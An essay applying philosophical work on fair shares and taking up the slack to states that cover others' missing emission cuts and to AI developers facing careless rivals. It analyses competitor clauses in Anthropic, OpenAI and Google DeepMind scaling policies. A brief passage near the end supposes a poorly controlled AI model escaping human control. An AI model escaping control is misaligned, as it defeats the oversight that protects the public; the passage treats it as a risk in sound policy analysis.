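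When several people could help, the duty to help at first falls on all of them together. They have to coordinate, perhaps by drawing straws or each taking an oar, and each then has a duty of justice to do a fairly assigned part. The philosopher Stephanie Collins argues that bystanders can't bear a duty together until they form a group that can make decisions. Miller replies that Collins still gives them a duty to form such a group, and that this duty makes little sense unless they already had a duty to carry out the rescue.

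If some rescuers refuse to do their share, Miller holds that their duties don't pass to the rest. If Ben and Charles borrow Mary's car and accidentally damage it, each owes half the cost of the repair. If Ben won't pay, Charles may have reason to pay Ben's half, since Mary shouldn't suffer for her generosity, but he isn't obliged to. Miller makes an exception for groups whose members join on the understanding that each will cover for the others. Strangers at the water's edge have no such agreement, and AI developers don't make one just by competing in the same industry, though they could sign one.

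One objection is that Mary may lose some money while the people in the water will lose their lives. Miller replies that the ability to protect someone's basic rights isn't enough to create a duty of justice, because something must also connect this rescuer to this victim. Being close by connects a lone rescuer to a victim. But if five rescuers are equally close to five victims, nothing makes any one rescuer responsible for all five victims. Four rescuers who refuse to help are still there and still able to help. Miller thinks principles of justice set out what each of us should do, assuming that others will follow them too.

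That assumption is the weakest part of the argument. We often need principles for dealing with people who break the rules. Kugelberg and Stemplowska mention just war theory, which sets out what a state under attack must do even though the attacker won't comply. Miller accepts that other moral reasons can apply when the assumption fails, but it isn't clear why some of these couldn't be reasons of justice that give the remaining victims a right to rescue.

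In practice Miller asks a lot of the fifth rescuer. After saving one victim, she has a very strong reason to try to save the others, provided the burden isn't excessive, and she may well have a humanitarian duty to do so. Miller compares this duty to a duty of gratitude. A person who ignores it is at fault, but nobody has a right to demand that she fulfil it. If the fifth rescuer goes home, the victims she left have no complaint of injustice against her, and nobody may force her to stay. They do have such a complaint against the four who did nothing, and bystanders would have been permitted to use reasonable force to make those four help.

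In the testing programme, this would let a government make each idle company do its 30 units, but would not let it make the careful developer do the idle companies' 60 as a matter of justice. The careful developer might still be wrong to refuse the extra work. It also couldn't cite its rivals' neglect as a reason to do less than its own 30, because Miller thinks justice requires a full share even when others don't do theirs.

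Physical closeness can't explain what AI developers owe to people all over the world. But Miller's earlier chapter *Taking up the slack?* (2013) raises the same question about world poverty, fishing quotas and greenhouse gas emissions, where the parties share responsibility for avoiding a harm without being near anyone who might suffer it. If Miller's argument applies to developers, it applies because they share responsibility in this way.

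### The temptation to hold back

In the 1981 article "Who Is Starving Whom?", Cohen argues from the effects of a society's moral code. According to DiGiovanni, Cohen fears that if this code included a duty to make up for what others fail to give, many people would conclude that they could give nothing without making the world any worse. Murphy holds that fairness matters in its own right, while Cohen defends it here on the grounds that a public rule of "do your fair share" would have better results than a more demanding one.

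Cohen uses the same reasoning to decide whom to blame. Suppose people starve because many of the affluent gave nothing and the rest, knowing this, gave only a tithe. Cohen holds that only those who gave nothing are responsible, because blaming the others as well would weaken everyone's motive to give. DiGiovanni replies that both groups could be responsible. Cohen also seems to confuse whether people are responsible with whether blaming them is useful. It might be useful not to blame people even if they are partly responsible.

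Cohen writes that someone inclined to contribute could "legitimately infer" that people with more tender consciences would make up for his holding back. That prediction may be sound, but it doesn't reduce his share under Finley's distinction between what others will do and what they ought to do. For the people who need help, though, the prediction is what matters, because they lose out if he and enough others act on it, whether or not anyone had a good excuse.

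Finley refers readers to Ridge for an argument against the claim about incentives. Ridge's way of dividing burdens also gives some reason to doubt that claim. If victims bear part of the burden when someone defaults, the defaulter can't assume that the outcome will be the same as if he had done his share.

DiGiovanni raises a standard objection to moral rules justified by their good consequences. Whenever covering for others would do more good than stopping at a fair share, the rule should allow an exception, and with enough exceptions it will require the same as Singer's principle. DiGiovanni also finds it absurd that giving more than one's share would be wrong if generosity discouraged others. That seems less absurd for companies, since a developer that paid for an entire testing programme might well do more harm than good if this led two rivals to close their own testing teams. Whether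 generosity discourages others is an empirical question, and DiGiovanni thinks conspicuous generosity is more likely to encourage them.

Cohen's argument applies only to a duty that people know about in advance, so it counts more against promising to cover for rivals than against actually doing so. A developer that publishes a missing test after its rivals have set their budgets gives them no reason to cut those budgets, at least the first time. If it does this every year, they will learn to rely on it.

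Chahboun, whose comparison with the game of Chicken is a newer version of Cohen's worry, adds that duties of justice arise only where there is a certain reciprocity among the people who have them. A duty to take up slack may destroy that reciprocity if it rewards whoever commits first to doing nothing. This would be a reason to doubt that the duty is one of justice, even when taking up the slack works.

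### Positions in between

Chahboun also partly defends fair shares. *The limits of nonideal duties* (2024) argues that three common objections to Murphy's account fail, and that fair shares may create duties to third parties at least as extensive as those of slack-taking. In the testing programme, for example, the careful developer had to publish its existing tests because doing so was no burden, and its share rose to 50 units when everyone divided up the backlog.

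Chahboun also argues that defenders of slack-taking tend not to say where the duty ends. Murphy gives a definite limit. For a company's board, "what this would cost us if everyone contributed" is a more useful limit than "whatever is reasonable", even if competition makes that cost hard to calculate.

Bob's medicine raises the question of whether someone must still do their fair share when it seems to achieve nothing. *A Kantian Justification of Fair Shares Climate Ethics and Imperfect Duties* (2026) deals with a similar problem about individuals' emissions, whose effects on the climate are hard to trace. It bases the duty to do a fair share on the agent's will, so the duty doesn't depend on showing that one person's emissions cause a particular harm.

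Contractualists also reach an intermediate position, but for different reasons. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is right if one could justify it by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, one compares different people's objections to it. Suppose three boys are drowning and two of the three bystanders refuse to help. If the third could easily save one boy but might drown trying to save the others, she could reasonably reject a duty to save all three. But the boys could reasonably reject a rule that let her ignore two of them without even considering whether to save them. A principle that leaves that decision to her might be acceptable to everyone.

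Now suppose that world poverty would end if everyone in rich countries gave 5% of their income, but some very wealthy people won't give their share. Everyone else might then have to give 10% to cover the shortfall. These donors would lose only money, while the needy might lose their lives, so the needy have the stronger complaint and the donors should give the extra.

One recent contractualist proposal would leave the decision to contributors in the poverty case as well. It makes a fair share enforceable but lets each contributor decide how much slack to take up, provided she can give the people affected a reason they would accept. A company that set its own limit would be tempted to set it low, though for a risk to the general public it would have to justify that limit to a great many people.

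### A rich company and a catastrophic risk

AI developers differ from Jane in two important ways. The harm they could help prevent may be catastrophic, and some of them are very rich. Wealth affects the size of a developer's fair share. If shares are proportional to revenue, and the careful developer earns two-thirds of the three companies' total revenue, it owes 60 of the 90 units even if it has no duty to take up any slack.

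Wealth also removes some common reasons for limiting what morality can demand. The philosopher Bernard Williams objected that theories like Singer's would make people abandon the friendships, causes and projects that give them a reason to go on living. A company has no such life to lose, though its employees and investors may lose money if it spends more on safety. Murphy's argument doesn't rest on such losses, so it still applies to the rich. But as Kugelberg and Stemplowska observe, unfairness is unlikely to defeat a duty when the burden is light enough and other people's interests are weighty enough. If a company could pay for the missing tests out of its profits, and those tests would appreciably reduce the chance of mass deaths, the unfairness of having to pay is a poor reason not to run them.

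Miller's argument holds up better, mainly because it allows for a humanitarian duty to pay for the tests. High stakes and ample profits make such a duty more likely. Miller could still insist that nobody may force the company to pay, and that if it refuses, the people who suffer have a complaint of injustice only against its rivals. This position is harder to accept when thousands of those people died because nobody ran a test that the company could easily have afforded.

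Cohen's is the only argument here that higher stakes can strengthen, because it concerns the safety of the people at risk as well as fairness to contributors. Suppose the careful developer would do 30 units and each of its two rivals, left to itself, would do 20, for a total of 70. If the careful developer promises to do 60 whatever happens, and the rivals respond by doing nothing, the total falls to 60 and everyone is less safe. If the rivals were going to do nothing anyway, the same promise doubles the total from 30 to 60, so Cohen's worry gives the careful developer no reason to hold back.

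## Whether willing states must cover other states' missing emission cuts

Governments face much the same problem over greenhouse gas emissions. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, almost every state accepted the goal of keeping global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. But the treaty let each state choose its contribution. The pledged cuts are too small to meet the goal, some states aren't keeping their pledges, and nobody can force them to. A state that means to do its share has to decide whether to also make some of the cuts that others fail to make.

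### What there is to share out

Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for hundreds of years, so the eventual warming depends mostly on how much people emit in total. Scientists can therefore estimate a *carbon budget*, the amount that humanity can emit while keeping a given chance of staying below a given temperature. Caney (2016), in *The Struggle for Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World*, put the budget for an even chance of staying below 2°C at a trillion tonnes of carbon, about half of which people had emitted by 2011. Bourban (2026), in *Climate Policy after Paris*, cites an estimate that about five years of emissions at current levels would use up what remains of the budget for 1.5°C.

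Philosophers usually divide the cost of staying within a budget on one of three bases:

- *Contribution*: those who caused the problem should pay in proportion to what they emitted, much as people who break something should help to fix it.
- *Benefit*: those who gained from the activities that cause climate change should pay, even if other people did the emitting.
- *Ability to pay*: the wealthy should pay in proportion to their wealth.

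All three bases lead to the same conclusion for the United States. It is very rich, largely from an economy that ran on fossil fuels, and it has emitted 20 to 25% of all the carbon dioxide people have released, according to estimates in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Trump can leave the Paris Agreement behind*. The bases lead to different conclusions for a country that polluted heavily and stayed poor. In *Climate Change Burden Sharing*, McLaughlin (2019) gives priority to ability to pay, partly because it can serve as a proxy for historical responsibility, and exempts the emissions people need for subsistence. The 1992 UN climate convention, quoted in CORE Econ's *Climate justice*, combines the bases. It refers to states' differing responsibilities and capabilities and concludes that developed countries "should take the lead".

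A rich state's fair share of emission cuts can be more than it could make at home. Climate Action Tracker's *Comparability of effort*, a guide to rating national pledges, therefore counts both a state's domestic cuts and its help for poorer countries to make theirs.

The date from which assessors calculate shares also matters. Murphy's "from now on" test let idle rivals raise a careful developer's share, and climate assessors have run into the same problem. Utrecht University's *Countries' carbon budget math is broken* describes how recalculating each country's share from its current emissions requires too little of big polluters and leaves more for the countries that did least to cause the problem. The researchers would base shares on past emissions and capacity to act. After years of delay, some countries would then have to make sudden and drastic cuts.

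### Caney's six responses

Caney argues that a theory of climate justice assigns duties so that, if everyone does theirs, people get the protection they are entitled to, nobody does more than is necessary, and the burden is justly shared. If some states default, either people get less protection than they should, or somebody else does more than they should have had to. Caney asks who should bear this shortfall and lists six possible responses.

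*Target modification* means settling for a less ambitious goal. The people who will live with the extra warming then bear the burden of the shortfall, and Caney expects them to lose health, crops, livelihoods and land.

*Responsibility reallocation*, or slack-taking, means doing the share of a task that others have left undone. If a colleague doesn't mark her share of the exam scripts, perhaps I should mark hers as well as mine. Similarly, if some states don't cut their emissions, perhaps others should cut more.

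Caney calls the next two responses *burden-shifting*. In one, willing states cut emissions in ways that harm third parties, though they would ordinarily have to avoid such harm. They might build a dam that displaces indigenous people, or tax energy so heavily that poor households can't keep warm. In the other, victims of climate change may impose burdens on the states that defaulted, in ways that would otherwise be wrong. An island state being submerged by rising seas might copy a defaulter's patented technology without paying for it.

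*Compromising other moral ideals* means sacrificing something that matters for reasons other than justice. For example, a government might flood a valley of great natural value to generate hydroelectric power.

The sixth response, *changing the incentive structure*, aims to discourage future default. Governments can subsidise clean technology or set up institutions that reduce emissions, and citizens can campaign against fossil fuel subsidies. Caney cites an estimate that governments spent $548 billion on such subsidies in 2013, four times what they spent on renewable energy, and that only 8% of the money reached the poorest fifth of the population.

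The list is useful because the argument about slack tends to assume that the loss must fall on either victims or willing contributors. Caney adds bystanders, the natural world and the defaulters themselves. Including a response on the list doesn't mean recommending it. Harming bystanders looks especially hard to defend, since they may have had no part in the emissions or the default.

Caney denies that any one of the six options is right for everybody, because agents differ in how much they have relative to what they are entitled to. It would be implausible to ask a Bangladeshi villager to emit less because others have defaulted, but it might be right to ask a wealthy American. Agents also differ in what they can change. A lawyer can bring climate cases, students can press their university to sell its shares in fossil fuel companies, and a government can do much more than either. Caney would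 judge each option by a general theory of justice, because a dam or a fuel tax affects people's food, health and land as well as the climate.

This seems right, but a government that would rather not cut emissions further can use it as an excuse by claiming that its particular strengths lie in diplomacy. Caney would have to answer that wealth and power increase what an agent owes, so a rich, influential state may owe both diplomacy and further cuts.

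### When one state in four withdraws

Suppose four states, A to D, each emit 10 billion tonnes a year and need to cut their total from 40 billion tonnes to 24 billion. They are equally responsible for the problem, so each owes a cut of 4 billion tonnes. State D then withdraws and cuts nothing.

| Annual cut (billion tonnes) | All comply | D leaves, others do no more | A, B and C cover for D | Only A and B cover for D |
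|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 5.3 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 5.3 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 5.3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Emissions left | 24 | 28 | 24 | 24 |

If the other three stop at their fair shares, the world misses the target by 4 billion tonnes every year. If they split D's missing cut equally, each must cut a third more than its fair share. Each state's cost will probably rise by more than a third, because states tend to make their cheapest cuts first. If cost grows with the square of the cut, each of the three pays 78% more than under full compliance. If C is too poor to do more and A and B split D's cut between them, each pays 125% more.

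If D changes its mind after four years and starts cutting its 4 billion tonnes a year, emissions return to 24 billion tonnes a year, but the extra 16 billion tonnes are already in the atmosphere. To make up for them over the next four years, D would have to cut 8 billion tonnes a year, and even that would be too late if the carbon budget ran out in the meantime.

### The plea for taking up the slack

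Schwenkenbecher (2013) argues in *Bridging The Emissions Gap* that states like A and B should make the larger cuts. At the time, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimated that by 2020 the cuts states had promised would fall 8 to 13 billion tonnes a year short of those needed to keep warming below 2°C. This shortfall is called the *emissions gap*.

Many governments had made their better offers conditional. Australia promised to cut emissions by 5% from 2000 levels unconditionally, and by 25% if the world agreed on an ambitious treaty. Schwenkenbecher accepts that holding back can be justified if it punishes defaulters and so gets them to comply, or if a contribution would be wasted, as when three people face an armoire that takes four to lift. But every tonne cut helps limit warming, even if other states do nothing. And because so many pledges depend on one another, a state that refuses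 to cut gives others a reason to refuse too, while one that makes a large cut helps meet the conditions others have set.

The argument for willing states doing more than their fair share is that leaving other states' emission cuts unmade would be unjust and irreversible. It would be unjust because it would harm future people, above all the poor, who did least to cause the problem. While there is still time, willing states can get defaulters to contribute instead of covering for them, but after that they can only choose whether to cover for them.

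Schwenkenbecher considers two complaints of unfairness. The first is that a state that does more than its fair share falls behind its rivals. Schwenkenbecher rejects this, as do Miller and Hohl and Roser's *Stepping in for the Polluters?* (2011), because a state that does only its fair share also falls behind those that do nothing, so the complaint would excuse it from doing even that. The second is that a willing state has to make up for other states' failures. Schwenkenbecher agrees that this is unfair, but thinks the imminent and irreversible danger outweighs it, provided the willing state doesn't suffer a greater unfairness than the victims would.

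So the duty falls on capable states, meaning those with the wealth and technology to make large cuts, and grows with their capacity. Schwenkenbecher gives no formula for how much extra each owes. In the example, C would probably be excused, and A and B would each owe cuts of up to 6 billion tonnes unless that was more than they could bear. The extra cuts may be less of a burden than they look, because every state eventually has to bring its emissions close to zero. A state that takes up slack is partly making its own required cuts early, and it may gain by exporting the technology. Starting early is still expensive, though. One plan for carbon-free energy in Australia would have cost about 3% of GDP for ten years.

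A and B would also have a claim to relief later. Schwenkenbecher suggests that they might then cut more slowly, receive compensation, or pay less towards helping countries adapt to climate change. Cutting more slowly would work only while they still had cuts to make, since it would be perverse for A to reopen its coal plants to collect what D owed it. If compensation seems unlikely, Schwenkenbecher thinks that affects how much A is able to do, but doesn't remove its obligation to do what it can.

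Schwenkenbecher has two replies to Murphy, and both are open to objection. The first is that Murphy's limit suits persistent problems, whereas the emissions gap was an emergency with a 2020 deadline. That deadline has passed and UNEP still reports a gap, so the problem now looks persistent. The second is that Murphy's limit applies only to duties of beneficence, whereas states must cut emissions because emissions do harm. That justifies requiring A to make its own cut of 4 billion tonnes, but it is less clear why a duty not to harm would require A to prevent harm done by D. Perhaps A's remaining emissions, which would have been acceptable if everyone had complied, become harmful once D's default pushes the total past the emissions limit. If so, A can't treat D's missing cuts as entirely D's responsibility.

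### Whether extra cuts achieve anything

Hohl and Roser reach a similar conclusion, arguing that because dangerous climate change violates human rights, states willing to do their part have a reason to make up for those that aren't, though other considerations could outweigh it. They accept that this is unfair but don't consider the unfairness decisive. They don't specify how many extra tonnes a state must cut, and they think the duty can take different forms, so each state has to work out what extra contribution it can make.

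Their more distinctive argument answers the charge that extra cuts are useless, for example because of carbon leakage, in which cuts in one country cause emissions to rise in another. They reply that nobody has made the empirical case for this, and that even if somebody did, a willing state could take up the slack in another way, such as paying for clean power stations or sea defences in a poor country. The second reply is stronger, since the first depends on how good the evidence was in 2011. But sea defences only help people live with the consequences of a missing cut, and they won't prevent every harm.

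Maltais (2014), in *Failing International Climate Politics and the Fairness of Going First*, asks more of economically powerful states for a different reason. Maltais argues that because there is little time and international negotiations keep stalling, the best hope is for these states to cut emissions rapidly at home and show that their people can still prosper. Maltais admits that the costs and risks of going first can be very large, which raises the question of whether it is fair to expect this of any state.

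On this argument, the amount D fails to cut doesn't determine how much A should cut. A needs to cut enough to convince the others, which might take more or less than its share of the missing 4 billion tonnes. The argument is also much weaker if nobody is likely to follow A, whereas Schwenkenbecher's would still apply, because each tonne A cuts would still reduce the harm.

There are good reasons to doubt that others will follow. Maltais (2016), in *A Climate of Disorder*, lists six obstacles to effective climate politics:

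- A great many states and industries with different interests have to cooperate.
- Fossil fuel producers are rich and well organised, and have a lot to lose.
- The countries that have emitted most are generally not the most vulnerable.
- The benefits arrive late, since it takes about a century to see 60 to 90% of the warming from a given emission.
- There is no natural leader.
- The investment required is enormous, and people disagree about which technologies will work.

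The lack of a natural leader is most relevant to going first. When states agreed to protect the ozone layer, the United States had its own reasons to pay for cuts and bring in other states. With climate change, even the largest emitters need most of the world to act before they see much benefit. Maltais discusses negotiating in a smaller club, since twenty-five countries produce over 75% of emissions. But existing clubs such as the G20 have made little progress so far, and clubs tend to leave out the countries most at risk. Maltais concedes that this analysis leans towards pessimism because it assumes that states mostly follow their interests.

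Cities, as well as other states, could take up the slack. Bourban thinks replacing the Paris system would take too long, and puts more hope in national and city governments. Cities control a good deal of transport, land use and energy supply, and many have adopted climate policies without waiting for their national governments. Cities inside D could therefore make some of the 4 billion tonnes of cuts that D is missing.

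### The second American withdrawal

On 20 January 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement for a second time, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The administration also stopped international climate finance and cancelled $4 billion in outstanding pledges to the Green Climate Fund, which pays for projects in developing countries. According to UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025*, projected warming had fallen since the year before, but the US withdrawal would undo about 0.1°C of that improvement.

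The global shortfall is far larger than one country's missed cuts. UNEP's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) puts global emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent. Even if states carry out all their pledges, including the conditional ones, emissions in 2035 will be 6 billion tonnes too high for a path that stays below 2°C and 16 billion too high for the best remaining path to 1.5°C. The 1.5°C path requires a cut of 45% by 2035, but the new pledges would deliver only 11 to 15%. Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C* reports that the pledges would lead to 2.6°C of warming this century. Every further five years at current emissions adds around 0.1°C to the peak.

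The 16-billion-tonne figure already includes some of Caney's target modification. UNEP used to measure the gap against a path that kept warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. It now considers that path impossible, and uses one on which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. The gap would have been 25 billion tonnes against the old path. UNEP had little choice, because no policy can now make the cuts missed in earlier years, which is the irreversibility Schwenkenbecher warned about. But the change in effect moves part of the shortfall onto the people who will live through the overshoot.

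Other rich states don't seem to have filled the gap the United States left in climate finance. The Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is affiliated with the German Green party, says they significantly reduced their own contributions, and it criticises European governments for failing to lead. It cites a forecast that total development aid, the source of most climate finance, would fall by 9 to 17% in 2025. The forecast includes very large American cuts, and aid had already fallen by 9% in 2024, so these figures don't show that the American exit caused other states to give less. But the remaining partners in schemes to help South Africa, Indonesia and Vietnam move away from coal said they would carry on, even though the United States had withdrawn more than $4 billion.

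Pledged emission cuts are so far below what is needed that probably few states could complain about making up for other states' missing cuts. Schwenkenbecher quotes the philosopher Henry Shue, who says that rich countries like to present themselves as refusing to do *more* than their fair share until others act, when in fact many are refusing to do even that much.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave an advisory opinion on states' legal duties to protect the climate. By the foundation's account, it confirmed that all states have these duties, under human rights law as well as environmental treaties, whether or not they belong to the climate treaties. Each state can be held responsible for its own contribution even though many states cause the harm together. An advisory opinion doesn't bind states as a judgment does, but this one makes it hard for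 a government to argue that it may do less because the United States has left.

It doesn't follow that the government must do more. The opinion comes closest to requiring this on finance, where developed countries must support developing ones "in a manner and at a level that allows for the achievement" of the 1.5°C goal. If the goal determines the level of support required, that level doesn't fall when one donor leaves, but the wording doesn't specify who must make up the difference.

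### How far states resemble rival firms

States dealing with emissions and companies competing to build AI share some difficulties. Each would like the others to make the sacrifices and worries about falling behind, and no authority can reliably make them all contribute. Conditional pledges such as Australia's resemble AI companies' offers to slow down if their rivals do.

A state that cuts emissions first may face higher energy prices, and some of its industries may suffer, but it usually keeps its territory, its tax base and its seat in the negotiations. A company that outspends its rivals on safety can lose its position in the market. Schwenkenbecher's limit, the capacity of the willing party, is less stable for a company because the extra contribution can reduce what the company is able to do next year.

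The other large difference is that emission cuts are interchangeable, while only some safety goods are. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so a cut by A fully replaces one that D failed to make. The climate argument for covering others' shortfalls therefore applies fairly well to research and shared tests, but poorly to safeguards that each company has to put in place for itself.

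## The case for pressing rivals to do their part

The third answer is that a rival's neglect mostly strengthens a developer's duty to seek rules and agreements that bind everyone, and adds much less to its duty to do the rival's work. This answer is attractive mainly because a law can make rivals adopt the safeguards that a careful developer can't put in place for them. Caney has the same idea in his sixth response to defaulting states, which is to change the incentives that lead them to default.

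The third answer also avoids much of the disagreement between the other two. Murphy and Miller object to shifting a burden from people who shirk to people who don't, but a law that makes each of three developers do its own 30 units of testing shifts no burden. Singer and Finley want the people at risk to be protected, and such a law gives those people the protection of all 90 units. On Miller's view, a government may enforce those shares.

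Suppose the careful developer has done its 30 units and could do 30 more this year. It could put them into tests, which would give the public 30 more units of protection, or into campaigning for a law that would make each of its two idle rivals do 30 units a year. If the law lasted five years, it would produce 300 units, so campaigning would be the better choice if it raised the chance of the law passing by more than ten percentage points. Nobody can estimate that effect with any confidence. The calculation also ignores timing, since a law may take years to pass and the tests would start protecting people at once.

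Campaigning for a good law is also a safety good, so rivals can neglect it as well, or even fund a campaign against the law. The careful developer then has to ask whether it owes more than its fair share of the lobbying, and Singer and Murphy would disagree about that too.

### Advocacy as the price of going ahead

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, proposed in 2023 that developers adopt *responsible scaling policies*, in which each developer names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards it would need before going further. METR saw that this could backfire if cautious developers stopped and incautious ones carried on, so it suggested an escape clause. A developer that thought its rivals' work posed unacceptable risks might in some scenarios continue its own, but only after exhausting other ways of preventing them, including "advocating intensively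 for regulatory action". It would also have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe, and keep pressing for limits on every developer, including itself.

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), traces how the policy's escape clause widened. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards an imminent global catastrophe, and in consultation with governments. In the October 2024 version, the clause applied if any developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own requirements, but it would acknowledge the overall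 level of risk and "invest significantly in making a case to the U.S. government" for regulation.

Under METR's clause, a developer had to try advocacy first and could proceed only if that failed. Anthropic's 2024 clause let the company proceed first and advocate afterwards. The order matters because a company that has already relaxed its safeguards has less to gain from a law that would restore them.

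In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It had committed to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. The new policy separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to adopt alone. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation, and the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, a research institute, describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

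Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the revised policy kept existing safeguards but changed the starting point for future ones. Anthropic used to start from a high level of safeguards and reserve the right to lower it if rivals fell short. It now starts from a lower level and will raise it if other companies raise theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

### What Anthropic promises about its competitors

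Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, rests on a collective-action argument. The total risk depends on what every developer does. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others trained and released models without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This could make the world less safe. Anthropic adds that this situation hasn't yet arisen.

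An appendix contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that have probably helped double the pace of AI progress.

- *Anthropic is in the lead.* If it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
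- *Competitors have strong safeguards.* If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it can.
- *A competitor has a better safeguard.* If it has strong evidence that a rival has found a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay anything.

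These commitments don't cover a negligent rival. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are level, and one of those competitors has poor safeguards. The first promise to delay doesn't apply because Anthropic isn't in the lead. The second doesn't apply either, because it requires every competitor to be careful, and it would also not apply if Anthropic lacked information about any of them. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, regards the three commitments mainly as signals of intent and thinks their benefits and drawbacks are both fairly small.

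A different clause covers negligent rivals. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If the company concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high level of risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds of marginal risk, the report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how that comparison affected the decision, and set out the benefits of continuing. The report must also describe what Anthropic did to raise public awareness of the risks and encourage regulation, including its dealings with policymakers and other developers. If marginal risk played a major part in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent oversight body, must both approve the report.

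In 2024 Anthropic promised to invest significantly in making the case for regulation. It now promises to describe what it did, and it could keep that promise by reporting as little as two meetings and a blog post. But a published account lets outsiders judge the effort, and Anthropic must publish one even if it hasn't lowered any safeguard.

The bigger weakness is that Anthropic must first conclude that the risk is high. One reason it gave for the rewrite is that its tests can leave it unable to show whether the risk is low or high, and Karnofsky expects that uncertainty to last a long time. If it does, Anthropic may not have to give anyone an account of its advocacy until late, when there is least time left for a law to help.

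### Karnofsky's defence and GovAI's complaint

Karnofsky willingly supports the rewrite and thinks a promise to pause unilaterally was never a good idea. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause, perhaps for years. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models fell short of those thresholds, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgments. He expects Anthropic to find it easier to be honest about risk when an honest answer can no longer force a pause that he thinks would do the world no good.

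He also doubts that stopping would persuade anyone. He argues that in the current climate Anthropic would look deluded, and that companies close behind would use the pause to raise money, hire and overtake it. He rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma because these companies would carry on even if they trusted Anthropic to stop. He thinks a developer near the front is a more credible advocate of slowing down, just as an offer of a draw means more from the player who is winning.

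The defence also holds that a developer's own safety work is a form of lobbying. In Karnofsky's experience, policymakers care a great deal about feasibility and are much more willing to require what developers already do than what nobody has tried. If he is right, a developer that publishes risk reports also makes a law requiring them more likely. There is some evidence for this. Anthropic points out that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require safety frameworks like those companies first adopted voluntarily.

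Williams and Freund accept much of the defence. They think the collective-action problem is real, and they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise that Anthropic was unlikely to keep. But they argue that if only strong regulation can solve the problem, and existing regulation is too weak, Anthropic should push harder for it. They write that its efforts "seem to lag behind what its own logic suggests", though they recognise that the political environment makes this difficult.

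The complaint seems fair. Anthropic's reason for not binding itself is that safety at the higher levels needs collective action. The less likely that action looks, the more Anthropic needs to do to bring it about. Karnofsky's view that sufficient regulation isn't likely explains why advocacy is hard, but that view is already part of the excuse for not pausing, so it can't also excuse a modest effort at advocacy.

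The two sides also disagree about what would get governments' attention. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have prompted action. They think a report admitting unacceptable risk won't have the same effect if the company releases the model anyway. Karnofsky accepts that stopping as a warning could one day be right, but he won't commit to it in advance because he can't specify the circumstances. Neither side cites a developer that has tried this.

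### Matching a careless rival

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have clauses about competitors. In the versions in force in October 2025, which Williams and colleagues quote, neither company promised to lobby.

OpenAI's clause allows the company to lower its safeguards if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer has built or released a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that lowering its own safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information to prove that it is.

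In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that it might not adopt its own safety measures unless others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but still held that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry uses them. It also allowed for weaker security on a model no more capable than public models with weak security.

OpenAI's clause sets the best minimum standard, because it requires OpenAI to stay safer than the rival whose carelessness it cites. Google DeepMind gives the reason for collective action but does not promise to seek it. Of the three companies, only Anthropic treated a rival's neglect as a reason to go to the government.

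Williams and colleagues doubt that a developer can safely rely on such clauses. The developer would have to know that the rival's model is that capable, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. Developers have trouble judging the capabilities and safeguards of their own models, and they know less about anyone else's.

The judgment about total risk will often be wrong. A terrorist who can't get help from a careful company's model will turn to the careless rival's only if he knows it can help him and he can easily switch. Two poorly guarded models may also be more useful to him than one. Harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of people who receive it. If one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second like it roughly doubles the chance that at least one escapes.

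Even if every judgment were accurate, the combined result could be bad. One careless company could lead others to lower their standards, or each company could make small concessions without anyone tracking the total. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends a career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each owner can argue, as Smith and Jones did about the overloaded rescuer, that its own precautions would have made no difference. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable.

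A developer therefore can't justify lowering its own safety standards by lobbying for strict rules. If it lets its standards fall toward those of its most careless rival, it adds to the danger, and the lobbying offsets that only if the rules arrive in time.

### What developers have lobbied for

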